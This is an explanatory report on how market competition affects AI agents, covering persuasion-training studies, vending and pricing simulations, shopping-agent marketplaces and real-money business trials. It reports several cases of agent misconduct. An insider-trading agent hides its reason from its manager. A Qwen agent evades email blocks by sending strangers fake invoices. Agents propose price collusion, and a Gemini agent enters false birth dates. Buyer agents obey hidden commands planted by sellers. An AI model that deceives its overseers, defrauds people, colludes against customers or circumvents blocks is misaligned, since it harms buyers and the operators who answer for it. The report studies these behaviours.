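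Allmendinger and colleagues attribute corrective actions such as those at Cruise and Meta to pressure from regulators, courts or the press, not to disclosure in securities filings. Cruise recalled the software in all 950 of its vehicles after an accident in October 2023. Meta shut down Facebook's face-recognition system eight months after a court approved a $650 million privacy settlement. Bad press can also threaten sales, so these cases do not rule out a role for customers.

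The opposing view is that competition for customers rewards early release more than care. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* warns that a developer that delays a model for more testing may lose market share to less cautious rivals. If a delay would cost a developer $340 million in sales, or 2% of Anthropic's third-quarter revenue, and a serious incident would cost it $5 billion, the delay pays only if it reduces the chance of that incident by at least 6.8 percentage points. The developer would ignore any harm beyond its own $5 billion loss.

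The risk of losing customers can make developers take more care to prevent failures that customers notice, while rushing work on other failures. Liability raises the cost of an incident for both careful and careless developers, but it does not remove the advantage of releasing first. A testing requirement that applied to every competitor would reduce that advantage, because customers could not avoid the delay by switching to a developer that skipped the tests.

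## How competition for profit changes agents' conduct

Competition for customers puts pressure on AI agents as well as on the companies behind them. A developer or operator may train a model on what sells, which changes the model and can affect everything it does afterwards. An operator may also put an unchanged model in charge of a business where honesty costs money. This second kind of pressure may affect conduct only while it lasts, like the deadlines and managers' notes that made the toner buyers ignore the regulation.

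### Training on what sells

El and Zou (2025), in *Moloch's Bargain*, trained two small open models, Qwen3-8B and Llama-3.1-8B, to win over an audience in three tasks: selling products, writing campaign statements for election candidates, and writing social media posts about news stories. In the sales task, a model read a real product description from Amazon and wrote two pitches. GPT-4o-mini played twenty customers with different personas, who each read the pitches, commented on them and chose one. El and Zou then trained the model on the pitch that most customers preferred. In a second version, the model also learned to predict the customers' comments. El and Zou instructed the models to stay truthful.

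The table shows results for the version with comments. Each trained model competed against its original version, so a 50% win rate would mean no improvement. GPT-4o compared the messages with the source texts and flagged misrepresentation in the sales pitches and disinformation in the other two tasks.

| Task and model | Contests won after training | Flagged messages before training | Flagged messages after training |
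|---|---|---|---|
| Sales, Qwen | 50.5% | 0.9% | 1.3% |
| Sales, Llama | 55.9% | 2.3% | 2.6% |
| Elections, Qwen | 53.0% | 5.7% | 7.2% |
| Elections, Llama | 54.9% | 5.1% | 6.4% |
| Social media, Qwen | 57.5% | 1.7% | 4.8% |
| Social media, Llama | 52.4% | 7.8% | 5.5% |

In one example, the original model's pitch for a watch case did not mention the material. After training, the pitch described "soft and flexible silicone", which appeared nowhere in the product description.

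El and Zou's abstract makes the sales result sound stronger than it is. It pairs a 6.3% increase in sales with a 14% rise in deceptive marketing, but these figures come from different versions of the training. The 14% is also a relative increase, from 2.3% to 2.6%, or about three more misleading pitches in 1,024. When El and Zou repeated the check on the original model, the rate varied between 1.8% and 2.5%, so the increase could be noise. The social media result for Qwen is much clearer, as it produced about 49 false posts in 1,024 after training, compared with 17 before.

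### Why training on sales can favour false claims

Nobody rewarded the models for lying, but choosing the winning pitch can have the same effect. Write *f* for the share of pitches that contain a false claim and *q* for the chance that a false pitch beats an honest one. If a model writes pitches in pairs, the share of false pitches among the winners is

*f* + *f*(1 − *f*)(2*q* − 1).

Suppose 2% of pitches are false and a false pitch beats an honest one 60% of the time. About 2.4% of the winners are then false, so a model that learned to imitate the winners would make false pitches a fifth more often after one round of training. If buyers saw through false pitches and chose them only 40% of the time, the share would fall to 1.6%.

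El and Zou's simulated customers had little chance of detecting a false pitch because they read the pitches but not the product description. In a test with people, participants preferred the trained Llama model's pitches in 56% of 925 comparisons, but they also judged only the advertisements and had not bought or used the products. El and Zou acknowledge that real users might penalise invented claims.

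The results also depended on the audience. When El and Zou described the simulated people only by traits such as age, education and income, misrepresentation in sales still rose by 18% on average, but disinformation in elections did not change on average and encouragement of unsafe behaviour on social media fell slightly. There seems to be no independent replication yet. The models were also small, and El and Zou did not test whether developers could prevent the damage by adding alignment training like Anthropic's.

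OpenAI's service already places some limits on training models for politics. It rejected the election task when El and Zou tried to train GPT-4o-mini on it, but they found no comparable restriction on training models to sell or to attract attention.

### A simulated year of running vending machines

Li, Acquisti and colleagues (2026), in *Emergent Misaligned Communication in Long-Horizon Multi-Agent LLM Commerce*, studied commercial pressure on agents that received no further training. They analysed 20 runs of Vending-Bench Arena, a simulation maintained by Andon Labs. Each run had agents, usually four, operating competing vending machines at one location for a simulated year. Each agent started with $500, paid $2 a day in fees and went out of business after ten consecutive days without paying. The agents bought stock and set prices, and they could see one another's prices and send one another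 emails, money or goods.

The models' instructions were to run a profitable business and included nothing about honesty or collusion. The simulation therefore tested how well the alignment they learned in training filled that gap.

The 13 participating models sent 2,583 emails, and Li and colleagues classed 12.6% of them as misaligned. Misaligned emails appeared in all 20 runs. About 65% of these emails contained false statements of fact, and about 21% involved collusion. In one, an agent running on Claude Opus 4.6 invited a competitor to charge $2.50 for standard items and $3.00 for water, because low prices were reducing everyone's profits.

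Claude Sonnet 4.6 did the initial sorting without seeing which models had written the emails. Ordinary code then checked claims about matters such as payments against the simulation's records. When Li and colleagues repeated the whole process with models from Google and OpenAI, they got similar rates of 11.5% and 10.4%. One researcher labelled 50 emails by hand and agreed with Claude's initial sorting on 92% of them. But Claude caught only four of the seven emails the researcher considered misaligned, so the true rate may be higher.

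An email could be flagged as misaligned without being deliberately dishonest. The sender's reasoning was available for 218 flagged emails and confirmed a bad intention in only 33, mostly to collude. It confirmed none in the 131 emails with false statements, although the researchers saw only summaries of the reasoning. Many false statements may have been careless, though a careless error can cost the other business as much as a lie. In 137 cases, an agent made a false claim about a payment that it could have checked in its bank records. In 73% of those cases, it had read the records within the previous simulated day.

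### What made misaligned emails more likely

An agent's odds of sending a competitor a misaligned email were 1.65 times as high if it had recently received one from that competitor. This would raise a 10% chance to about 15.5%. The odds were 1.58 times as high when the sender was short of stock. Misaligned emails became less common as the year went on, and the researchers could not determine why.

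Li and colleagues do not claim that these conditions caused the misconduct. For example, two agents arguing over a missing delivery might both make false claims about it without either imitating the other. The link with received emails is stronger than the link with low stock. It remained when the researchers compared each agent with its own usual behaviour, although the odds ratio fell to 1.42. The link with low stock was weaker when the Google and OpenAI models did the classifying, and could then have been due to chance.

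Jérémy Scheurer, Mikita Balesni and Marius Hobbhahn tested an AI agent under financial pressure in 2023. The GPT-4 agent, which managed a simulated share portfolio, traded on an insider tip and then hid the reason for the trade from its manager. Li and colleagues found no clear link between falling revenue and misaligned emails, but they could measure the revenue trend for only 196 emails.

The share of misaligned emails ranged from 3.5% to 38.1% across twelve models and showed almost no correlation with how much profit a model made when running a business alone. The sample is too small to rule out a moderate correlation, but the result gives operators little reason to assume that a better business agent will also be more truthful.

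The study also does not show how much of the misconduct was due to competition. The models earned an average of $1,447 with competitors and $3,076 alone, but the researchers did not compare their honesty in the two settings. A direct test would give the same agents the same business with and without rivals and count false statements to suppliers and customers. Another would add one sentence asking for honesty to the agents' instructions.

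### High prices without an agreement

Sellers can harm buyers without lying to anyone. If each seller expects a price cut to start a price war, all of them may keep prices high without discussing it. *Who Leads and Who Collects* (Lee, 2026) simulates a market with four sellers. With profits scaled up for readability, each seller earns about $200 per period at the price a monopolist would choose and $80 at the competitive price. A seller that undercuts the others can earn $340 for one period.

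Suppose the others respond by charging the competitive price forever. The seller that undercut them gains $140 once and loses $120 in every later period. With *β* again standing for the value today of a dollar earned next period, undercutting does not pay if

*β* > (340 − 200) / (340 − 80) ≈ 0.54.

This is deterrence working against customers. The price war is the penalty, and the offence it deters is offering buyers a better deal.

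In 2020, the economist Emilio Calvano and colleagues showed that simple software can learn by itself to charge more than the competitive price. They used Q-learning, in which a program tries different prices and keeps a score of how profitable each has been in each situation. After long training, competing programs kept prices high by punishing price cuts with cuts of their own, then gradually returning to the high price. Few businesses could let software experiment for that long.

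Language models can set prices above the competitive level without being trained to do so. In *Algorithmic Collusion by Large Language Models* (2024), Fish, Gonczarowski and Shorrer had two GPT-4 agents set prices for competing firms over 300 periods. The agents could not communicate, and their instructions asked for long-run profit without suggesting collusion. Prices still rose above the competitive level. When the instructions repeated the importance of profit, the firms together earned nearly as much as a monopolist would. When the instructions added that undercutting the competitor usually increases sales, prices were lower but still above the competitive level.

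To investigate why this happened, Fish and colleagues rewound the simulation and replaced an agent's written plan. The agent set higher prices when the new plan was a sentence about avoiding price wars, and lower prices when it was a plan to undercut the competitor. The main result also held for the newer GPT-5.2.

An operator may not expect this. When the researchers asked ChatGPT whether it would lead a seller to collude, it said no and called collusion illegal and unethical. That answer may be accurate about explicit price-fixing, but a seller can't use it to predict the prices that two such agents will reach by watching each other.

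### When the sellers' agents differ

Competing firms will often use different agents, which can make high prices harder to sustain. Keppo, Li and colleagues (2026) tested this in *On the Fragility of AI Agent Collusion* with agents based on DeepSeek-R1, an open reasoning model. The table shows how far average prices exceeded the competitive price in a market with two sellers.

| Sellers | Price above the competitive level |
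|---|---|
| Two agents told to value future profit | 22% |
| One told to value future profit, one told to consider only the current period | 10% |
| One that sees its rival's past prices, one that does not | 7% |
| A language model and a Q-learning program | 2–8% |
| A larger and a smaller language model | 21% |
| Three similar agents | 36% |
| Four similar agents | 11% |
| Five similar agents | 3% |

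The last two rows may make larger markets look more competitive than they were. Keppo and colleagues compared all prices with $1.47, the competitive price for two sellers. In Lee's market, which appears to use the same demand settings, the competitive price for four sellers is about $1.33. By that standard, the four agents' average price of $1.63 was about 23% above the competitive price.

Using models from different companies does not reliably prevent collusion either. Lee tested inexpensive models from Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and DeepSeek in various combinations as the four sellers in a market. When all four sellers used the same model, the Claude sellers captured 79% of the extra profit available from collusion, the Gemini sellers 72% and the DeepSeek sellers 24%. The OpenAI model's prices often drifted so high that its sellers lost customers and earned less than they would have under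 competition.

A market with two Claude and two Gemini sellers captured 92%, more than either model did alone. A market with one seller from each company captured only 2%, but the effect of mixing was no longer statistically significant after correcting for the number of combinations tested. The two studies suggest that high prices are harder to sustain when sellers have different goals or information, while mixing models from different companies may make this easier or harder.

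Evidence from real markets is consistent with the concern. Lee cites a study of German petrol stations in which margins rose after both stations in a local market adopted pricing software, but not when only one did.

### Why antitrust law may not apply

Antitrust law generally prohibits price coordination only when competitors have agreed to it. If a competitor had accepted the vending agent's proposal to align prices, that would have been an agreement. Li and colleagues note that such an agreement violates US and EU law even if nobody carries it out. Agents that reach the same prices by watching each other may have made no agreement. Fish and colleagues quote a warning that such conduct may be very difficult to prosecute, because the businesses may not know what strategy their software has learned.

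In May 2026, Daniel Glad of the US Department of Justice said that a company cannot claim to have a serious compliance programme if nobody there understands how its pricing technology works. That gives firms a reason to test their agents, but it does not make high prices illegal without an agreement.

Authorities can also restrict the information that sellers share. According to Keppo and colleagues, the US Justice Department's case against RealPage, whose software recommends rents to landlords, targeted this sharing. Their experiment supports the approach, since prices fell when one seller could not see the other's past prices. Such restrictions would be less useful in online shops, where anyone can look up a competitor's price.

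Fining the firm that raises prices first could miss the firms that benefit most. In Lee's mixed markets, Gemini tended to set the highest prices but earned less than Claude and DeepSeek, which charged slightly less and won more customers. Instructing agents not to collude may not work either. Lee describes an experiment from *Institutional AI: Governing LLM Collusion in Multi-Agent Cournot Markets via Public Governance Graphs* (Bracale Syrnikov et al., 2026) in which a written prohibition did not reduce collusion but an external enforcement mechanism did.

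### Buyers' agents that take the first offer

Sellers have less reason to offer good value if buyers do not compare offers. In *Magentic Marketplace*, Bansal, Hua and colleagues (2025) simulated a market in which customers' agents searched for restaurants or building contractors, questioned the businesses' agents and paid for an order. The customers' agents chose the first proposal they received in 60–100% of cases, depending on the model and the type of business, and rarely chose the third.

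Competition can reward speed over quality, since a restaurant's agent that pauses to check whether outdoor seating is available may lose the order to one that says yes immediately. When the number of search results rose from three to 100, customers' total benefit fell by 4% with GPT-4o, 44% with GPT-5 on minimal reasoning and 65% with Claude Sonnet 4.

False advertising also influenced some agents. Bansal and colleagues gave certain businesses invented awards, fake customer reviews, scare stories about competitors' food or hidden commands telling agents to choose them. GPT-4o and two small open models often paid these businesses, and hidden commands sometimes led them to send all their payments there. Claude Sonnet 4.5 resisted almost every attempt, but in some tests it always accepted the first proposal, which gives sellers little reason to improve.

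These were 2025 models, and newer ones may compare offers more carefully, but sellers can adapt too. Bracale Syrnikov and colleagues cite research in which platforms and sellers independently learned to exploit shopping agents' biases, harming consumers without any agreement between them.

### When honesty sells

Competition can also reward honest dealing. The eBay sellers whose growth collapsed after a first complaint had a strong commercial reason to avoid one. Deposits reduced misrepresentation among the GPT-4o sellers, though less clearly during a price war. Even in El and Zou's experiment, the Llama model attracted more readers on social media after training while spreading less disinformation.

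Whether competition rewards honesty depends largely on what buyers find out and when. In the earlier calculation, a false pitch beat an honest one 60% of the time. Suppose the operator waits until the returns period ends and trains only on sales of products that customers kept. If buyers return more than a third of the falsely advertised products and none of the others, honest pitches produce more lasting sales and the training favours honesty. Training on clicks or same-day sales lacks this correction because it doesn't take returns into account.

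Product returns work against false claims that buyers can discover after purchase, such as a watch case that turns out not to be silicone. They work less well for claims that buyers cannot check even after using the product, such as how a supplier treats its waste. They do nothing about high prices, which buyers can see but cannot avoid unless some seller undercuts the others. They also don't help with false news stories, because a reader who enjoys one has no product to return.

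## What happened when agents traded with real money

Since 2025, a few companies have let AI agents run shops, haggle over second-hand goods and start businesses with real money. The trials were small, and the organisers bore most of the losses. But the trials show what happened, and who responded, after an agent lost money or annoyed a customer.

### A shop in an office fridge

In spring 2025, Anthropic and Andon Labs, the company behind the vending simulation, had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office for about a month. The shop was a fridge, some baskets and a tablet for self-checkout. Anthropic's *Project Vend* describes how the agent, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set prices and answered customers' messages. It was instructed to make a profit and warned that it would go bankrupt if its balance fell below zero.

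Claudius lost money, in part because it quoted prices without checking its costs. After an employee jokingly asked for a cube of tungsten, a heavy metal, other staff started ordering them too. The shop's value fell most steeply because Claudius bought a large batch of metal cubes and priced them below what it had paid. When a customer offered $100 for a six-pack of a Scottish soft drink that cost $15 online, Claudius only promised to keep the request in mind.

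Customers also talked Claudius into discounts and free goods, including a tungsten cube. It offered Anthropic employees 25% off, although they made up about 99% of its customers. On an item that cost $3 and sold for $4, that would remove the whole profit. When an employee questioned the policy, Claudius agreed and announced that it would end discount codes, but it offered them again within days.

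The employee's criticism therefore had only a brief effect, and the threat of bankruptcy did not stop the giveaways. Anthropic suspects that training Claude to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant requests. The customers profited from this weakness, so they had little reason to discipline the seller as customers are supposed to. Claudius was firmer about safety, refusing orders for sensitive items and requests for instructions on making harmful substances.

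### What made the shop profitable

A second phase went much better. According to Anthropic's follow-up report, *Project Vend* (2025), loss-making weeks largely disappeared, and the business opened machines in New York and London. Claudius now ran on Claude Sonnet 4 and later Sonnet 4.5. The organisers had also rewritten its instructions, improved its tools and added two more agents, a "CEO" called Seymour Cash and an agent that designed T-shirts and other merchandise.

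| Improvement | Likely source, besides newer models |
|---|---|
| More realistic prices and delivery times | A required check with research tools before each quote |
| Fewer sales below cost | Stock records that always showed what Claudius had paid |
| Fewer unwise discounts | New instructions, the CEO agent, and customers who had tired of asking |
| Profit on some tungsten cubes | The merchandise agent and an engraving machine that Andon Labs bought |

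Anthropic does not attribute any of these improvements to Claudius learning from its own losses. People studied the results and changed the agent.

The organisers changed several things at once, so it isn't clear how much the newer models contributed. Anthropic counts the required checks among the most useful changes, while Andon Labs credits better models, according to *Andon Labs が Pion を公開した理由* (technews, 2026). Running the old model with the new tools, and the new model with the old ones, would help settle this.

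The CEO agent, Seymour, was a direct attempt to put pressure on Claudius. It set sales targets and ruled on requests to treat customers leniently. After it started, discounts fell by about 80% and free items halved. But Seymour approved about eight times as many lenient requests as it refused. It also tripled refunds and doubled store credits, which cost the shop the whole sale price. Anthropic thinks the shop may have become profitable despite Seymour. Seymour ran on the same model as Claudius and shared many of its blind spots, so it was unlikely to correct them.

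### When customers set traps

Claudius remained easy to fool. One employee proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance. Seymour drafted terms for 400 pounds at 65 cents a pound, with one side paying the other the difference if the market price changed. Seymour cancelled the plan after another employee pointed out that a 1958 US law bans trading in onion futures.

After an employee reported shoplifting, Claudius tried to hire them as a security officer for $10 an hour, which is below California's minimum wage. Claudius also mishandled a vote on what to call the CEO agent. An employee named Mihir had suggested "Big Dawg", and a colleague convinced Claudius, without evidence, that a whole part of the company had voted for that name. The colleague then proposed changing the name to "Big Mihir", and Claudius announced that Mihir had been elected chief executive. The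 organisers had to take back control and give it to Seymour.

In each case, someone corrected the agents before the mistake cost much. An outside customer who found a profitable trick would have no reason to correct them. Anthropic also let *Wall Street Journal* reporters test Claudius, and they too found ways to get free goods. The losses stayed small partly because Claudius could not pay suppliers itself and had to check with a person before buying.

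### Agents haggling for their owners

Anthropic's *Project Deal* (2026) describes a week-long test market in December 2025 in which AI agents represented both buyers and sellers. The participants were 69 Anthropic employees, who offered personal belongings such as books and a snowboard. Claude interviewed each person for less than ten minutes about what they wanted to buy and sell and at what prices. Their agents then negotiated without consulting them. Each participant had $100 to spend, which Anthropic paid out as a gift card adjusted for what they bought and sold.

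The agents agreed on 186 deals worth just over $4,000 in total, and the participants exchanged the goods in person. The participants were broadly satisfied, and 46% said they would pay for a service like this.

Anthropic secretly ran three more versions of the market at the same time. In the market that counted and one of the others, every agent used Claude Opus 4.5, then Anthropic's most capable model. In the remaining two, each participant had an equal chance of getting Opus or Claude Haiku 4.5, Anthropic's smallest model. The table compares how people with Opus and people with Haiku fared.

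| Outcome | Difference with Opus |
|---|---|
| Deals completed per person | About 2 more |
| Price received for the same item | $2.68 higher |
| Price paid for the same item | $2.45 lower |
| Satisfaction with each deal, from 1 to 7 | 0.2 points higher, not statistically significant |
| Fairness rating, where 4 means fair to both sides | None (4.05 against 4.06) |

The average price was about $20, so using a weaker agent cost the owner roughly an eighth of the price. In one case, Opus sold a broken folding bicycle for $65, while Haiku sold the same bicycle to the same buyer for $38.

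People with the weaker agent generally did not notice. Anthropic showed participants what their agents had bought and sold in all four markets and asked them to rank the results, without saying which model had produced them. Of the 28 people who had Opus in one mixed market and Haiku in the other, 17 preferred the Opus result and 11 the Haiku result, a split that chance could easily produce. With so few people, the survey could have missed a modest preference, and some participants may have cared more about which items they got than about the price.

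Nobody lost money because of a weak agent, since Anthropic carried out only the deals from an all-Opus market. But real customers would find the difference between the models even harder to notice, because they would see only one result. Ratings based on these answers would have given the two models nearly the same score, so buyers would have had little reason to switch to the better one. People also couldn't easily make up for a weaker model with tougher instructions, because telling an agent to bargain hard had no statistically significant effect on whether it sold an item or on the price.

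### Mistakes that a return rate would miss

One agent bought its owner the same model of snowboard he already had. In an ordinary shop, he might have returned it, and the return would have counted as an error. The few dollars that a Haiku agent overpaid would not have shown up that way.

Card networks and online shops could measure agents' mistakes by comparing return and dispute rates for agents' orders with those for similar orders people placed themselves. Those rates would miss overpayment, because a buyer who does not know that another agent would have paid less has no reason to dispute the charge. Researchers would also have to compare the prices different agents paid for the same goods, as Anthropic did. Anthropic's market was an easy test for shopping agents, because the buyers and sellers were all colleagues. One participant asked for a friendly agent because he did not want to seem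 like a haggler at work.

### A shop and a café with rent to pay

In April 2026, Andon Labs put agents in charge of two larger businesses that serve the public. Luna, an agent running on Anthropic's models, manages a shop in San Francisco called Andon Market. It started with $100,000. Schäfer reports in *KI-Geschäft in San Francisco* that just under $62,000 was left after about four months. Luna had sold 800 products for about $25,000, while using Anthropic's models alone had cost about $26,000.

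Employees corrected some of Luna's decisions. Luna wanted customers to ask for each price over a telephone in the shop instead of reading price tags. Staff ignored the instruction and labelled the goods, but Luna still set the prices, and it charged $48 for one book with a printed price of $25. *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker* (Stan, 2026) reports that Luna dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, but only after a reminder of the policy that Luna had written.

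*On Running a Real Business*, a post in the voice of the shop's agent, Luna, from its first two weeks, says that Andon Labs gave it "a real lease, real employees, real consequences". The consequences fall mainly on other people. Fortune (2026) reports that Andon Labs formally employs the shop's staff and guarantees their pay. Without that guarantee, Luna's poor sales could have cost the staff their wages, at no loss to Luna.

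Mona, an agent running on Google's Gemini, manages a café in Stockholm. By mid-May the café had taken $5,700 in sales, and Mona had spent more than $16,000 of its $21,000 budget (Landymore, 2026, *Researchers Put Google Gemini in Charge of an Entire Coffee Shop*). Some of the money went on setting up the café, but Mona also ordered canned tomatoes that no dish on the menu used and 3,000 rubber gloves. Andon Labs suspects that Mona forgot past orders once they no longer fitted in its context window, the amount of text a model can consider at once.

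Willison (2026), in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*, quotes Andon Labs as saying that the baristas responded to Mona's strangest purchases by putting them on a "Hall of Shame" shelf in view of customers. A human manager would see that shelf every day, but for Mona the lesson would last only if somebody kept it in the agent's notes or instructions.

The café was still losing money in November. Tuutti (2026), in *Mona, the AI running a Stockholm café, still can’t turn a profit*, reports that it made fewer than ten sales on most days and that running the model often cost at least as much as the café took in that day. An ordinary owner might have closed it by then, but Andon Labs keeps both businesses open to learn from them, so market selection has not yet removed either agent.

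### Told to make as much money as possible

The most harmful conduct occurred in a trial with looser instructions. Bottleneck Labs' *7 AI models ran real businesses* (2026) describes an experiment in which seven agents, each on a different model, got $300, a computer, a bank account and an email address. The organisers told them to make as much money as they could. In 72 hours the agents sent 2,797 emails and earned nothing from customers. They spent about $360 of their own money, and running the models cost the organisers another $2,800.

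An agent running on Alibaba's Qwen 3.8 emailed software developers unrequested reviews of their code and offered to sell them more detailed ones. When its email services limited or blocked its messages, it switched to sending invoices through the payment company Stripe, which emails them to recipients. It sent strangers 50 invoices totaling $12,350 for work it had not done. In its reasoning, the agent considered whether this was too aggressive and concluded that it was a legitimate way to make a sale. A Grok 4.5 agent also used invoices to get around an email limit.

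The email services had penalised the Qwen agent by blocking it, much as banks block agents' payments. The agent treated the block as an obstacle and found a worse method. Complaints worked better, but only because people acted on them. When recipients complained about the spam, Bottleneck Labs stopped the agent and cancelled the invoices. An operator hoping that some recipients would pay might have waited.

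Not every agent given the same instruction resorted to spam. GPT-5.6 Sol sent 20 sales messages, got no replies and tried something else. Most of the agents spent most of their time asleep, including one that slept for more than 40 hours in a row. Each model was run only once, so these differences could reflect the business each agent happened to choose as much as its training.

### Fifteen companies in 77 hours

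On 30 November 2026, Andon Labs began a similar test with newer models and stricter rules. Its *Make Me a Million-Bench* lists results for 15 online businesses, five per model. Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Agents Ran 15 Real Businesses for 77 Hours* that each business began with $1,000, and that the rules banned unsolicited messages and required easy refunds and delivery within 24 hours.

| Model | Sales | Revenue | Average loss per business |
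|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 0 | $0 | $89 |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 11 | $698 | $203 |
| Gemini 4 Neon | 1 | $128 | $256 |

Every business lost money, even before counting the cost of running the models. By contrast, the earlier GPT-6 Astra turned $500 into $15,515 in a simulated year of vending, according to Andon Labs' *Opus 5.5, GPT-6 Sol and Grok 4.7 on Vending-Bench* (2026).

Astra sold nothing but ranked first by three-day profit because it spent the least. It bought few advertisements, and it turned customers away because it read the delivery rule too strictly. An owner who chose agents by three-day profit would therefore pick Astra. Fable's highest-revenue business, which printed funeral programmes, also made the largest loss of all 15 businesses, at $503.

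The models also differed in honesty. Neon twice entered invented birth dates on sign-up forms and promised customers things it did not yet have. Fable refused to enter a false birth date, and Astra would not accept websites' terms of service on a business's behalf. All three had the same reason to complete the forms, so the difference probably came from their training, though a few incidents are weak evidence. They had little financial reason to be honest on the forms. Neon saved time by completing tasks that the other agents passed to a person, and Faisal reports no penalty for the false dates. In a three-day trial, a website has little chance to discover a false date and close the account.
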